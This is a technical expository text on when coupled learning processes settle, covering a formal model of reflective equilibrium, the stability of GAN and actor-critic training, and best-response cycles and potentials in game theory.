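Seven sentences allow 2,187 sets of commitments and a finite number of theories. Because of the rule for ties, every change raises $Z$. The argument for finite systems with a shared score therefore applies, and the process always reaches a fixed point.

That point need not be a global optimum, because each turn searches only one part. The process misses the global optimum with the same seven sentences if the weights change to 0.8 for account and 0.1 for each of the others. The best first theory for the same initial commitments is then a list of all five. The person adds the two consequences, $\neg s_1$ and $\neg s_2$, and the process stops at $Z = 0.967$. The theory with principles $s_2$ and $s_3$, paired with its seven consequences as commitments, would score 0.996. But switching to that theory alone would lower $Z$ to 0.933, and switching to those commitments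 alone would lower it to 0.900, so the person keeps five unconnected principles that restate the initial opinions.

### What faithfulness does

Beisbart and colleagues give two reasons for the faithfulness term. Initial commitments may have some credibility of their own, and someone who abandons too many of them may have changed the subject. The process cannot rewrite the initial commitments, $C_0$, so they work as an anchor, but a large enough gain in account or systematicity can outweigh a loss of faithfulness to them.

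The pull towards the initial commitments gets stronger as more of them are lost. In the seven-sentence run, losing one lowers the score by 0.002 in total, losing two by 0.008 and losing three by 0.018. A lost commitment also continues to count, so if a later theory were compatible with it, taking it back would raise the score.

The process would still stop if faithfulness compared each new set of commitments with the latest set instead of the first. Keeping the latest commitments would always give the highest faithfulness score, so the person would change them only for a gain in account, and the sum $\alpha_A A + \alpha_S S$ would rise with every change to either part. Faithfulness would then act as a penalty on each move, like the one in the proximal update, and earlier departures from the first set would no longer lower the score.

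This can change the result even in the small example. With weights of 0.35, 0.5 and 0.15, the original model stops after turn 3 with $s_3$ still among the commitments. Dropping $s_3$ would add 0.007 to the score through account, but subtract 0.009 because it would be the second departure from $C_0$. If departures are measured from the latest commitments instead, dropping $s_3$ is the first departure and subtracts only 0.003, so the person drops it.

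The sum that now rises does not depend on how close a state is to the start. Its maximum is 1, which any principle on its own reaches when paired with all its consequences. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, note that these states are the global optima when faithfulness has no weight, and excluded that setting from their simulations because it breaks the model. The starting point would still affect which of these states the process reached, but only through the path it took.

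### How often the process finds the best state

Beisbart and colleagues ran the model from 500 random starts on the seven-sentence pool, and 95% of the fixed points were global optima. With the four original starts and random weights, the figure was 88%. Freivogel and Cacean tested the model much more broadly. They generated 200 random sets of arguments on pools of six to nine sentences (12 to 18 with negations), tried 20 starting points for each pool size, and ran every combination with 36 different weightings.

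They also varied the model itself. One variant replaces the squares in the three measures with plain proportions, so that every mismatch counts equally. Another lets the person change their attitude to only one sentence per turn, which is more realistic and is necessary for larger topics. A reconstruction of Judith Jarvis Thomson's article on the trolley problem has 25 sentences, so without this limit each revision of the commitments would involve about 850 billion candidate sets.

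| Variant | Fixed points that are global optima | Global optima that the process can reach | Fixed points that are full equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 49% | 9% |
| Original, one sentence per turn | 33% | 27% | 5% |
| Plain proportions | 73% | 33% | 24% |
| Plain proportions, one sentence per turn | 45% | 14% | 20% |

The 76% is calculated over all fixed points together, so weightings that produce more of them count for more. The average share across the 36 weightings is about 66%. The share ranges from 98%, with weights of 0.1 for account, 0.7 for systematicity and 0.2 for faithfulness, down to 31%, with the stuck example's weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

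Full equilibria tend to be rare where global optima are common. With the weights that make 98% of fixed points global optima, almost none are full equilibria, because a score that gives account so little weight is highest in states where theory and commitments don't match. The share of full equilibria peaks at 52%, with weights of 0.5 for account, 0.1 for systematicity and 0.4 for faithfulness. Stopping short of a global optimum explains only a little of the low overall share. Freivogel and Cacean found that just 11.5% of global optima are full equilibria, so even an exhaustive search would rarely find one unless the weights favoured it.

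The original model found a global optimum about as often in large pools as in small ones. With one sentence per turn, global optima were found less often as the pool grew, which is a problem because that method is needed for large pools. The share of fixed points that are full equilibria also fell in all four variants. Freivogel and Cacean warn that their pools are too small to support conclusions about realistic ones.

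### Conservatism, starting points and bad values

The philosopher Richard Brandt complained in 1985 that the method seems to be "no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on the weights, which is easy to see in the variant with plain proportions. If the theory conflicts with an initial commitment, keeping the commitment lowers the score by $\alpha_A/N$ and giving it up lowers the score by $\alpha_F/N$. If faithfulness has the larger weight, the person never gives up an initial commitment. If account has the larger weight, the commitments always end up matching the theory exactly.

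Freivogel's *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* tests the charge by comparing the original model with two deliberately conservative procedures. One reduces the initial commitments to a minimal set of axioms and accepts exactly what follows from them. The other keeps the initial commitments if they are consistent and otherwise drops one at random. The model did significantly better than both for some weightings, generally those that put a lot of weight on account and systematicity. So the method can avoid conservatism, but only if someone chooses suitable weights. Across all weightings in the 2024 simulations, 54% of the fixed points the original model reached from inconsistent commitments were still inconsistent.

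Another worry is that people with different starting points will end up with different values. Rawls conceded that even one person might reach different equilibria, depending on their initial judgements and the course of reflection. Freivogel simulated pairs of random starting points on 13,000 sets of arguments and looked at the full equilibria they led to. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) summarises the results. A single starting point fairly often led to a unique result, but two different ones seldom led to the same result. Still, the pairs moved closer together, and far fewer were incompatible at the end than at the beginning. Far fewer positions could be equilibria than could be starting points, which counts against the charge that the method can justify anything.

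Freivogel concludes that several positions may be equally justified. That is a reasonable answer to the question of what a person may believe, but it is less useful for predicting which values a process will settle on, since a random draw between tied theories can decide the outcome.

The most serious objection is that the method may settle on bad values. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath point out that someone could start with the considered judgement that killing at random is morally required. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders answer that wide equilibrium exposes such a judgement to every relevant argument. They also argue that filtering it out beforehand would decide moral questions before the reflection meant to settle them. Some add that a scientist with a fixed commitment to creationism could also reach unreasonable findings while following scientific procedure.

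The formal model supports the objection. If the initial commitments are exactly the consequences of one principle, then account, systematicity and faithfulness are all 1 once the theory adopts that principle. $Z$ is then at its maximum, so the commitments never change, whatever the principle says. Background theories don't help much, because in the model they only add arguments, which can expose inconsistencies, but a bad principle may be consistent.

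### What the guarantee assumes

The philosopher David Copp objected that a person can change their mind while all the relevant facts stay the same, so the standard of justification drifts. The model excludes this by fixing the pool of sentences, the arguments, the initial commitments and the weights, which are everything that enters into $Z$ apart from the two parts. In real reflection, none of these stays fixed. People think of new cases and principles, and change their minds about how much simplicity matters.

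Suppose the person in the trolley example has already reversed the judgement about diverting the trolley and accepted the old principle as a commitment when a new principle enters the pool. The new principle forbids killing one to save five if and only if the killing uses the victim as a means, and it implies all three original judgements. If it had been in the pool from the start, the model would have adopted it and reached the maximum $Z$ of 1. But it fits the person's current commitments badly, so the process rejects it and $Z$ stays at 0.996. The process is guaranteed to settle only if sentences eventually stop arriving, and even then the order in which they arrived can determine where it settles.

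Changing the weights can make the process cycle. If the weight of faithfulness is raised to 0.8 in the final state of the seven-sentence run, with 0.1 for each of the others, the person takes back $s_3$ and $s_4$, and the theory regains $s_3$ as a principle. When the original weights are restored, the person reverses $s_4$, the theory loses $s_3$, and the person then drops $s_3$ too, which returns the system to that final state. Each step raises $Z$ under the weights then in force, and the cycle continues for as long as someone keeps switching between the two weightings.

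## Two parts with opposed scores

With opposed scores, the two-bit toy could only cycle. Neural networks usually change in small steps instead of jumping to a best response, which allows more outcomes. The system may circle its fixed point, spiral into it or spiral away from it, and small details of the procedure can determine which.

The best-studied example is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. It consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random noise $z$ into an artificial example $G(z)$, such as a picture of a face. The discriminator, or critic, estimates the probability $D(x)$ that an example $x$ is real. Training moves one quantity in opposite directions:

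$$V = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big].$$

The critic raises $V$ by giving real examples a high probability and generated ones a low probability. The generator lowers $V$ by making examples to which the critic gives a high probability. If both networks are powerful enough, there is only one fixed point, where the generator reproduces the distribution of the real data and the critic gives every real example a probability of one half.

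Goodfellow's team proved that training reaches this point, but Kodali, Abernethy and colleagues (2017) object in *On Convergence and Stability of GANs* that the proof assumes the critic gives its best response at every step. In practice, each network takes only a small step before the other moves.

### Circling in the smallest case

The smallest version has two parts that are single numbers. Part $x$ lowers the product $xy$ and part $y$ raises it. Each moves in the direction that improves its own score, with step size $h$:

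$$x \leftarrow x - hy, \qquad y \leftarrow y + hx.$$

The only fixed point is (0,0). Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) use this game in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* to compare ways of taking the steps.

If both parts step at once, the new squared distance from the fixed point is

$$(x-hy)^2 + (y+hx)^2 = (1+h^2)(x^2+y^2),$$

so every step multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1+h^2}$. With $h = 0.1$ this is only 1.005, but the effect compounds. The state goes round the fixed point in about 63 steps, and each lap takes it 37 per cent farther away.

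If the parts take turns, with $x$ first, then $y$ responds to the new $x$. Part $x$'s turn changes $x^2$ by $-hy(x_{\text{new}} + x_{\text{old}})$, and part $y$'s turn changes $y^2$ by $hx_{\text{new}}(y_{\text{new}} + y_{\text{old}})$. The two changes add up to $hx_{\text{new}}y_{\text{new}} - hx_{\text{old}}y_{\text{old}}$, so a full round leaves

$$x^2 - hxy + y^2$$

exactly as it was. For any $h$ below 2 this confines the state to an ellipse, and it circles without end. From (1,0) with $h = 0.1$, the distance stays between 0.976 and 1.026. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) prove a general version in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*. (Their cross term has the opposite sign because the raising part moves first.)

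Part $x$ scores better when $xy$ is lower, and its turn lowers $xy$ by $hy^2$. Part $y$ scores better when $xy$ is higher, and its turn raises $xy$ by $hx^2$. A judge that checked each turn would therefore never object. Bailey and colleagues also compare each part's total score with what it would have earned by keeping any one value throughout, and the shortfall stays below a constant however long the run.

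A small pull towards zero can make the system settle. Suppose each part is also penalized for its size, by $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}x^2$ or $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}y^2$, so that each step also shrinks the part by a factor of $1 - h\varepsilon$. With alternating steps, the distance from zero shrinks by the same factor per round on average, so any small positive $\varepsilon$ is enough. With simultaneous steps, the pull must overcome the outward spiral, so the system settles only if $\varepsilon$ is more than about $h/2$.

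| Steps, with $h = 0.1$, from (1,0) | Distance after 100 rounds | Distance after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.64 | 145 |
| Alternating | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Simultaneous, pull $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 0.61 | 0.007 |
| Alternating, pull $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 0.37 | 0.00004 |

### Pull and rotation

The same two ingredients, a pull and a rotation, appear near any fixed point. Let $z$ be the displacement from the fixed point, and let $M$ be the Jacobian of the joint update. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in number $i$'s step per unit change in number $j$. Close to the fixed point, the state moves at the rate $Mz$. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric and an antisymmetric part:

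$$M = S + A, \qquad S = \tfrac12(M + M^\top), \qquad A = \tfrac12(M - M^\top).$$

Half the squared distance changes at the rate $z \cdot Mz$. Since $z \cdot Az$ is always zero, this equals $z \cdot Sz$. The symmetric part therefore pulls the state in or pushes it out, while the antisymmetric part only rotates it. For the $xy$ game with a pull,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -\varepsilon & -1 \\ 1 & -\varepsilon \end{pmatrix},$$

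where the diagonal is the pull and the rest is rotation. This describes infinitely small steps. Finite simultaneous steps add the outward spiral.

Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018) introduced this split in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*. Under a shared score, $M$ is symmetric, so there is no rotation. They call a game Hamiltonian if $M$ is antisymmetric everywhere. Such a game obeys a conservation law, as a planet in orbit does.

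Opposed scores do not always produce rotation. In one of their examples, part $x$ lowers $x^2 + y^2$ and part $y$ raises it. The scores are exact opposites, but $M$ is symmetric. Part $x$ goes straight to zero and part $y$ grows without limit.

Rotation can also make a system settle where one part alone would not. Take

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -4 \\ 4 & -4 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is adapted from a matrix in Letcher (2020), *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*. With part 2 held at zero, part 1 moves away from the fixed point. With both parts free, the rotation carries the state through directions where part 2 pulls it in, and the inward pull is stronger. The precise test is whether all eigenvalues of $M$ have negative real parts. Here both real parts are −1, so the system settles if the steps are small enough. But part 1 comes to rest at the worst value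 it could have, given part 2. A state where small steps stop is therefore not necessarily one where every part is at its best response.

The split also describes only one state at a time. *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) cautions that one cannot in general write a whole game as the sum of a shared-score game and a Hamiltonian one.

### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) ask in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* whether real GAN training has enough pull. In their test case, the Dirac-GAN, each network has one parameter. All real data are at 0, the generator always outputs $\theta$, and the critic multiplies its input by a slope $\psi$. With the standard objective, training near the fixed point $\theta = \psi = 0$ behaves like the $xy$ game at half speed, with no pull.

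Suppose the generator starts to the right of the data. The critic increases its slope to separate the two, which pushes the generator to the left. When the generator reaches the data, the slope is at its steepest, so the generator overshoots. The critic then reverses its slope, and the same thing happens on the other side. A generator that starts exactly on the data stays there only if the critic's slope is zero.

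Real images resemble this artificial-looking example, in which all the data are at a single point. They occupy a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values, and the data don't force the critic to be flat in the directions that lead off that surface. Nagarajan and Kolter had proved that plain GAN training converges locally, under suitable assumptions, when the data instead fill the space with a smooth density. Mescheder and colleagues compare several methods in both settings.

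| Method | Change to training | Smooth density | Thin surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GAN | none | converges | can fail |
| Wasserstein GAN | caps the critic's steepness | can fail | can fail |
| WGAN-GP | penalises slopes that differ from 1 | can fail | can fail |
| DRAGAN | penalises slopes near real data that differ from a set value | converges | can fail |
| Instance noise | adds noise to real and generated examples | converges | converges |
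| Consensus optimisation | adds a pull towards states where both networks' gradients vanish | converges | converges |
| Zero-centred gradient penalty | penalises any slope | converges | converges |

"Converges" means convergence from a starting point close enough to the fixed point. WGAN-GP and DRAGAN fail to converge on the Dirac-GAN because they push the critic towards a nonzero slope even when the generator already matches the data. The Wasserstein GAN has a tie like the one in Powell's tour. Its best critic has slope 1 when $\theta$ is positive and −1 when $\theta$ is negative, and a critic that takes a fixed number of steps per round cannot follow the jump. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that WGAN-GP has nevertheless worked well in practice, but they do not explain why.

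### Penalising the critic's slope

On the Dirac-GAN, the zero-centred penalty is a charge of $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$ on the critic. The eigenvalues of $M$ become

$$-\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - \frac14}\,,$$

and their real parts are negative for every positive $\gamma$. Only the critic pays the charge, but this is enough, because the rotation keeps turning the generator's error into an error of the critic. Up to $\gamma = 1$, a stronger penalty makes the system settle faster. At $\gamma = 1$ the rotation disappears. Beyond that, settling slows down again. With $\gamma = 10$, the slower eigenvalue is −0.025, against −0.5 at $\gamma = 1$, because a nearly flat critic gives the generator almost no direction.

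For full-sized networks, the penalty applies to the critic's squared slope on either real examples ($R_1$) or generated ones ($R_2$). Mescheder and colleagues prove that training converges with either penalty if the generator can reproduce the data exactly, the critic can detect any deviation, the steps are small and training starts near the fixed point. Kim, Park and Hwang (2018) prove a similar local result for Wasserstein GANs in *Local Stability and Performance of Simple Gradient Penalty μ-Wasserstein GAN*. In their Jacobian, as in the Dirac-GAN's, the critic's block contains the pull, the generator's block is zero, and the blocks that connect the two networks produce the rotation.

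Neither theorem covers a freshly initialised network, which is usually far from the fixed point. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, for example, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on StackedMNIST, a set of images that combine handwritten digits in 1,000 ways. With $R_1$ alone, training diverged early, and with their preferred objective, no penalty strength from 0.1 to 100 prevented this. Their explanation is that real and generated images are far apart early in training, so a penalty on the real images does little to control the critic on the generated ones.

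Training with both $R_1$ and $R_2$ was stable but did not always reach a good state. Under the standard objective, the generator produced only 693 of the 1,000 combinations. It produced all 1,000 when the critic compared each generated image with a real one.

### Looking one step ahead

Extragradient methods change the steps and leave the scores alone. Both parts first take a trial step. Each then works out its best direction against the other's trial position, returns to where it was, and steps in that direction. In the $xy$ game this gives

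$$x \leftarrow (1-h^2)\,x - hy, \qquad y \leftarrow (1-h^2)\,y + hx.$$

An extragradient step is identical to a simultaneous step with a pull of strength $\varepsilon = h$, so the third row of the first table also describes extragradient steps with $h = 0.1$. Each step multiplies the squared distance by $1 - h^2 + h^4$, so the system settles for any $h$ below 1.

Optimistic methods replace the trial step with a prediction that the other part will repeat its last change. Part $x$ responds to $2y_{\text{now}} - y_{\text{previous}}$ instead of $y_{\text{now}}$. With $h = 0.1$, the distance again shrinks by about 0.5 per cent per step, with half as many gradient computations. When Gidel and colleagues applied such methods, together with averaging, to GANs on a standard set of small images, quality scores improved by 4 to 6 per cent over an earlier method.

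A judge that approves only immediate improvements would block some of the steps that help the extragradient method settle. At $(1, -0.05)$ with $h = 0.1$, an extragradient step moves $x$ from 1 to 0.995. With $y$ held still, this raises $xy$ from −0.05 to −0.04975, which is worse for part $x$. The step makes sense only because $y$ is about to become positive.

Averaging also doesn't change the steps. Gidel and colleagues prove that in the $xy$ game the average of all past states converges to the fixed point if the parts alternate, but moves away if they step simultaneously. Kodali and colleagues show that averages also converge in the wider class of games where each part's loss function is convex. GANs built from deep networks are outside that class.

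### Letting one part learn faster

Letting the critic learn fast enough to stay close to its best response does not work in the $xy$ game, because $y$ has no best response. Whenever $x$ is positive, a larger $y$ is better. Ten critic steps per generator step make the system rotate about three times as fast and bring it no closer to the fixed point. Mescheder and colleagues likewise found that different learning speeds did not help on the Dirac-GAN. The proof for the two-speed rule they tested assumes a best critic that changes continuously with the generator, but the Dirac-GAN has no best critic unless $\theta$ is zero.

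If $y$ also pays a charge of $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}y^2$, its best response is $y = x/\gamma$, which changes smoothly with $x$. A fast $y$ stays near that value, and the slow part then moves downhill on

$$F(x) = \max_y \left(xy - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}y^2\right) = \frac{x^2}{2\gamma}.$$

The slow part now has a fixed function to lower, much as it would under a shared score, and an engineer can monitor that function. But the fast part may have to learn much faster than the slow one. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and small steps, the rotation disappears only when $y$ learns at least 400 times as fast as $x$.

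Actor-critic methods in reinforcement learning also rely on separate speeds. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward they will bring. The actor's score is the critic's estimate, while the critic's score is its accuracy for the actor's present behaviour, so every change to the actor makes the critic slightly out of date. (A language model trained against a learned evaluator has the same problem.)

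As a minimal example, let the actor be a number $x$ with true reward $-x^2/2$. The reward peaks at zero and has slope $-x$. The critic holds an estimate $w$ of that slope and corrects it at rate $k$:

$$x \leftarrow x + hw, \qquad w \leftarrow w + k(-x - w).$$

For small steps, the actor approaches the peak without swinging back and forth if $k$ is at least $4h$. If $k$ is a hundredth of $h$, the actor follows an outdated slope, overshoots and swings back, and each full swing is only 27 per cent smaller than the one before.

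This critic, unlike the one in the $xy$ game, has a correct value to move towards, which supplies the pull. In their convergence proof from around 2000, Konda and Tsitsiklis make the actor's steps vanishingly small compared with the critic's. A faster critic can still be biased, though. If the estimated slope is always 0.2 too high, the actor settles at $x = 0.2$. Rajeswaran and colleagues apply the same idea to a planner and a world model, either of which can be the slow part.

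### Scores for which no method settles

All these remedies work near a suitable fixed point, or in games as simple as $xy$. Letcher proves that no method can work for every pair of smooth scores. In one of his games, part $x$ lowers the following function and part $y$ raises it:

$$xy - \frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{y^2}{2} + \frac{x^4}{4} - \frac{y^4}{4}.$$

For very small steps, half the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate $x^2 + y^2 - x^4 - y^4$. This rate is positive within distance 1 of the origin, except at the origin, and negative beyond distance $\sqrt2$, so the state ends up in the ring between the two. It cannot stop there, because the origin is the only state where both parts' slopes are zero. Letcher proves that alternating, extragradient, optimistic and several other methods almost surely keep moving forever in this game if their steps are small enough.

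His general theorem uses a game in which both costs rise to infinity in every direction. With a single cost, this would guarantee a minimum. In this game, both slopes are zero at only one point, and either part could improve on it by moving in any direction. A method must therefore let the costs grow to infinity, stop at that point, stop at another point where a part could still improve, or never settle. So if a method stays in a bounded region and avoids bad stopping points, no continuous measure of progress can improve at every step. Adding a good fixed point does not solve the problem, because the region from which the system reaches it may be arbitrarily small.

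Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020) show in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* how little it takes to break the $xy$ game. They let $x$ lower and $y$ raise

$$xy + \varepsilon\left(\frac{y^2}{2} - \frac{y^4}{4}\right).$$

For any small positive $\varepsilon$, there is an attracting loop about 1.15 from the origin, and methods that settle in the exact $xy$ game get trapped on it. This result assumes that step sizes shrink towards zero, a common way to deal with noisy gradients. Near the origin, an extragradient step of size $h$ pulls the state in by a fraction of about $h^2/2$, and the added term pushes it out by about $h\varepsilon/2$. With a fixed step of 0.1, the method would therefore still settle when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, but shrinking steps eventually fall below $\varepsilon$, and then the push is stronger than the pull.

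In another of their games, a good and stable fixed point lies inside a loop that repels the state, so a run that starts outside is very unlikely to reach it. Averaging doesn't help there either, because the average can converge to a state where each part could improve its own score by moving away. Both papers leave open whether such loops occur in full-sized GANs, and Hsieh and colleagues say they are not offering their examples as the main reason GAN training fails.

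### GAN stability in 2025 and 2026

GANs lost ground to other image generators partly because they were hard to train, but researchers still use adversarial training, especially to make models that produce an image in one step. Results since 2025 have been mixed. Huang and colleagues built a GAN with both gradient penalties and without the usual stabilising tricks, and it beat the older StyleGAN2 on a standard set of faces. Its Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images, was 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2, where lower is better.

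The architecture still matters. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Flow Models* that plain adversarial training "simply diverges" with a standard transformer. One reason they give is that the fixed point is not unique, since many generators produce the same distribution while assigning noise to images in different ways, and training keeps moving among them. They add a penalty on the squared distance between each noise input and the resulting image, and reduce it as training proceeds. This singles out one of the equivalent generators and makes training stable, but too strong a penalty makes the generator return the noise unchanged. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026) reports that when such a model covers the path from noise to image in many steps, training becomes less stable as the steps get shorter.

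In *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks*, Nowinowski and Krawiec (2026) instead pull the generator towards a running average of its own past versions. They prove that on the Dirac-GAN, a pull of any positive strength turns the circles into an inward spiral. The pull improved most of the image generators they tested, and one reached its usual FID on a set of faces with about a third of the training. A transformer-based generator got slightly worse, from 2.17 to 2.27. The average moves with the generator, so it is not an anchor. It resists fast circling but would do little against slow drift.

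Researchers have also made progress on balancing the two networks. An earlier recipe for larger generators used a larger critic and lowered the generator's learning rate. *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026) reports stable training without either change, using a critic that scores images at several resolutions.

Some failures appear only late in training. In *Latent Diffusion-GAN* (2026), an older adversarial method improved at first but began to diverge after about 1.3 million steps. Li, You and Huang (2026) investigated a similar decline in *ROAD*, a method for training one-step text-to-image generators. Their critic takes as input a random mixture of each image's features from a pretrained network. Researchers usually draw the random mixing once and keep it fixed. Image quality improved quickly, then oscillated and slowly got worse.

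The gap between the critic's average scores for real and generated images stayed large and almost constant while image quality fell, so it did not reveal the decline. When the researchers replaced the mixing in a trained critic with a new one, the gap dropped from about 5 to about 0, which shows that the critic's ability to tell the images apart depended on that particular mixing. In a separate test, real and generated images were harder to distinguish through the mixing used in training than through a new one, because the generator had learned to make errors that the training mixing obscured. Redrawing the mixing every 5,000 steps, while keeping everything both networks had learned, prevented the late decline.

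## Several parts, each with its own score

Two parts with exactly opposed scores are one extreme, and parts that share one score are the other. A planner, a world model and an evaluator fall in between, because a change that helps one may help or harm the others. Game theory covers all these cases if we treat the parts as players and their scores as payoffs.

A Nash equilibrium is a state in which every part is a best response to the rest:

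$$x_i \in \arg\max_{y} J_i(y; x_{-i}) \quad \text{for every part } i.$$

An equilibrium is therefore a fixed point of best responses. If each part must pick a single option, a game may have no equilibrium, as the opposed two-bit toy shows. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has one if the parts may mix, which means picking options at random with fixed probabilities. Game theorists call an equilibrium without mixing "pure".

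In a mixed equilibrium, all the options that a part mixes must score the same, since otherwise it would do better to drop the worse ones. The part can therefore change its probabilities among them without immediately lowering its score.

### Shapley's six-state cycle

In 1964 Lloyd Shapley published a game in which two parts cycle although their scores are not opposed. Each part chooses 1, 2 or 3. Part 1 scores 1 if the two numbers match. Part 2 scores 1 if its number is one higher than part 1's, with 1 following 3. All other scores are 0.

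| State before | Part that changes | Its score | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | part 2 | 0 → 1 | (1,2) |
| (1,2) | part 1 | 0 → 1 | (2,2) |
| (2,2) | part 2 | 0 → 1 | (2,3) |
| (2,3) | part 1 | 0 → 1 | (3,3) |
| (3,3) | part 2 | 0 → 1 | (3,1) |
| (3,1) | part 1 | 0 → 1 | (1,1) |

In the three remaining states both parts score 0, and any turn leads into the loop. In the only equilibrium, which is mixed, each part chooses each option a third of the time and scores 1/3 on average. In every state on the loop exactly one part scores 1, so each part averages 1/2, which is more than it would score at the equilibrium.

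Fictitious play, in which each part responds to the average of the other's past versions, leads to equilibrium when the parts' scores are exactly opposed. It does not stop the cycle in Shapley's game, where the parts go through the same six states in the same order and stay longer in each one. A part switches only after the other part has played its new option more often in total than its old one, and the lead that the new option must overcome keeps growing. In the long run, each stay is about 1.47 times as long as the last (the factor $r$ solves $r^3 = r^2 + 1$), so each lap takes about ten times as long as the one before. Each option's share of past moves swings forever between about 13 and 59 per cent.

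An engineer could easily mistake this for settling. If one lap takes a thousand moves, the next takes about ten thousand, and the system will look stable for thousands of moves at a time.

### When separate scores act like a shared one

Some games with separate scores always settle. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley described an important class of them in 1996. A potential is a single function $P$ of the whole state that changes by exactly as much as the score of whichever part moves:

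$$J_i(y; x_{-i}) - J_i(x_i; x_{-i}) = P(y, x_{-i}) - P(x_i, x_{-i}).$$

If a potential exists, every improving turn raises $P$, and a finite system must stop for the same reason as one with a shared score. The parts need not agree about which states are good. Suppose two parts can each use an old data format (0) or a new one (1), with these scores:

| State | Part 1's score | Part 2's score | Potential |
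|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| (1,1) | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 3 | 4 | −1 |

Both (0,0) and (1,1) are fixed points. Part 1 scores higher at (1,1) and part 2 scores higher at (0,0), but the system still settles at one of these points.

Monderer and Shapley proved that a potential exists exactly when the gains around every square of four states add up to zero. To go around a square, part 1 changes, part 2 changes, part 1 changes back and part 2 changes back. The gain at each step is that of the part that moved. In this example, the gains from (0,0) are −1, +2, −2 and +1, which add up to zero. If a potential exists, adding up the gains along a path from any starting state gives the potential's values.

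In the opposed toy, the four gains are each +1 and sum to 4, so there is no potential. Shapley's game also fails the test, on the square formed by options 1 and 2, where the gains sum to 3. With more than two parts, the test covers every pair of parts at every setting of the others. For a planner, a world model and an evaluator with ten versions each, that means checking 60,750 squares.

A system that fails the test may still settle. For instance, doubling part 2's scores in the format example makes the sum 3 but changes no best response. A system will settle if some function rises whenever the moving part's score rises, even if the amounts differ. Heinrich and colleagues note that a best-response cycle rules out even this weaker kind of potential, because the function would have to be higher at the end of the cycle than at the start.

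Potentials arise when parts compete for shared resources. Suppose several parts each choose a processor, and a processor with $k$ users delays each of them by $d(k)$. Each processor in use contributes $d(1) + d(2) + \dots + d(k)$ to the potential. A part that leaves a processor with $a$ users for one with $b$ users changes its own delay from $d(a)$ to $d(b+1)$, and the potential changes by the same amount. Robert Rosenthal introduced games of this kind, called congestion games, in 1973.

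A system with a potential eventually stops changing, but the potential may rise in very small steps. Suppose each pair of parts has a weight, and each part has two options and scores the total weight of its pairs with parts that differ from it. The total weight of all differing pairs is then a potential. With thirty parts and whole-number weights up to 10, this total cannot exceed 4,350. Each change raises it by at least 1, so there are at most 4,350 changes. If the weights can be thirty binary digits long, the limit rises to almost half a trillion changes.

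Such runs do occur. Alejandro Schäffer and Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1991 that for some weights and starting states, every sequence of improving changes is exponentially long in the number of parts. The billion-step tour along a Gray code needed a particular order of turns, but their examples take exponentially long in any order. Typical cases may take far fewer steps. Heinrich and colleagues cite a proof by Durand and Gaujal that a fixed rotation is, on average, the fastest order in random potential games.

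### How common cycles are

In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017) measured how common cycles are in two-part games by drawing both parts' scores at random with a chosen correlation between them. With ten options per part and a correlation of −0.7, which makes the game quite competitive, 97.3 per cent of games had at least one best-response cycle. With thirty options per part and no correlation, 36 per cent had cycles but no pure fixed point, 48 per cent had both, and 16 per cent had only pure fixed points.

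Best response is a crude rule, so they also tested six others, ranging from simple reinforcement learning to a rule that anticipates the opponent's next move. They ran each rule on 1,000 random games with twenty options, from 100 starting points per game. For each game, they computed what share of the options in cycles or fixed points were in cycles. This share predicted how often the learning rules failed to converge, with a weighted $R^2$ above 0.75 for every rule, where 1 is a perfect fit.

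The prediction works for groups of similar games but is less reliable for any single game. Some runs failed to converge even in games without cycles. When learning failed to converge, it did not closely follow the best-response loop, and Pangallo and colleagues describe the typical movement as chaotic.

With many parts and random scores, at least one cycle almost certainly exists. If all but two parts are held fixed and those two have two options each, there are sixteen equally likely patterns of best responses. Two of these are cycles, so the chance of a cycle is 1/8. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* that the chance is at least 1/8 for any number of options. Ten parts with two options each contain 1,280 independent two-part cases like this one. The chance that none of them has a cycle is $(7/8)^{1280}$, which is less than $10^{-74}$.

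But a loop need not trap the system, because a third part may have an improving change that leads out of it. Johnston and colleagues call a game connected if it has a pure fixed point and best responses can lead from every unsettled state to every such point. They prove that when the parts greatly outnumber the options per part, nearly all random games with a pure fixed point are connected, and the share of exceptions shrinks exponentially with the number of parts. In such a game, a typical state has many best responses leading in and many leading out. They show that these typical states can all reach one another, then link the unusual states to them. In simulations with ten thousand random games per size, the connected share was already close to 1 for fairly small games.

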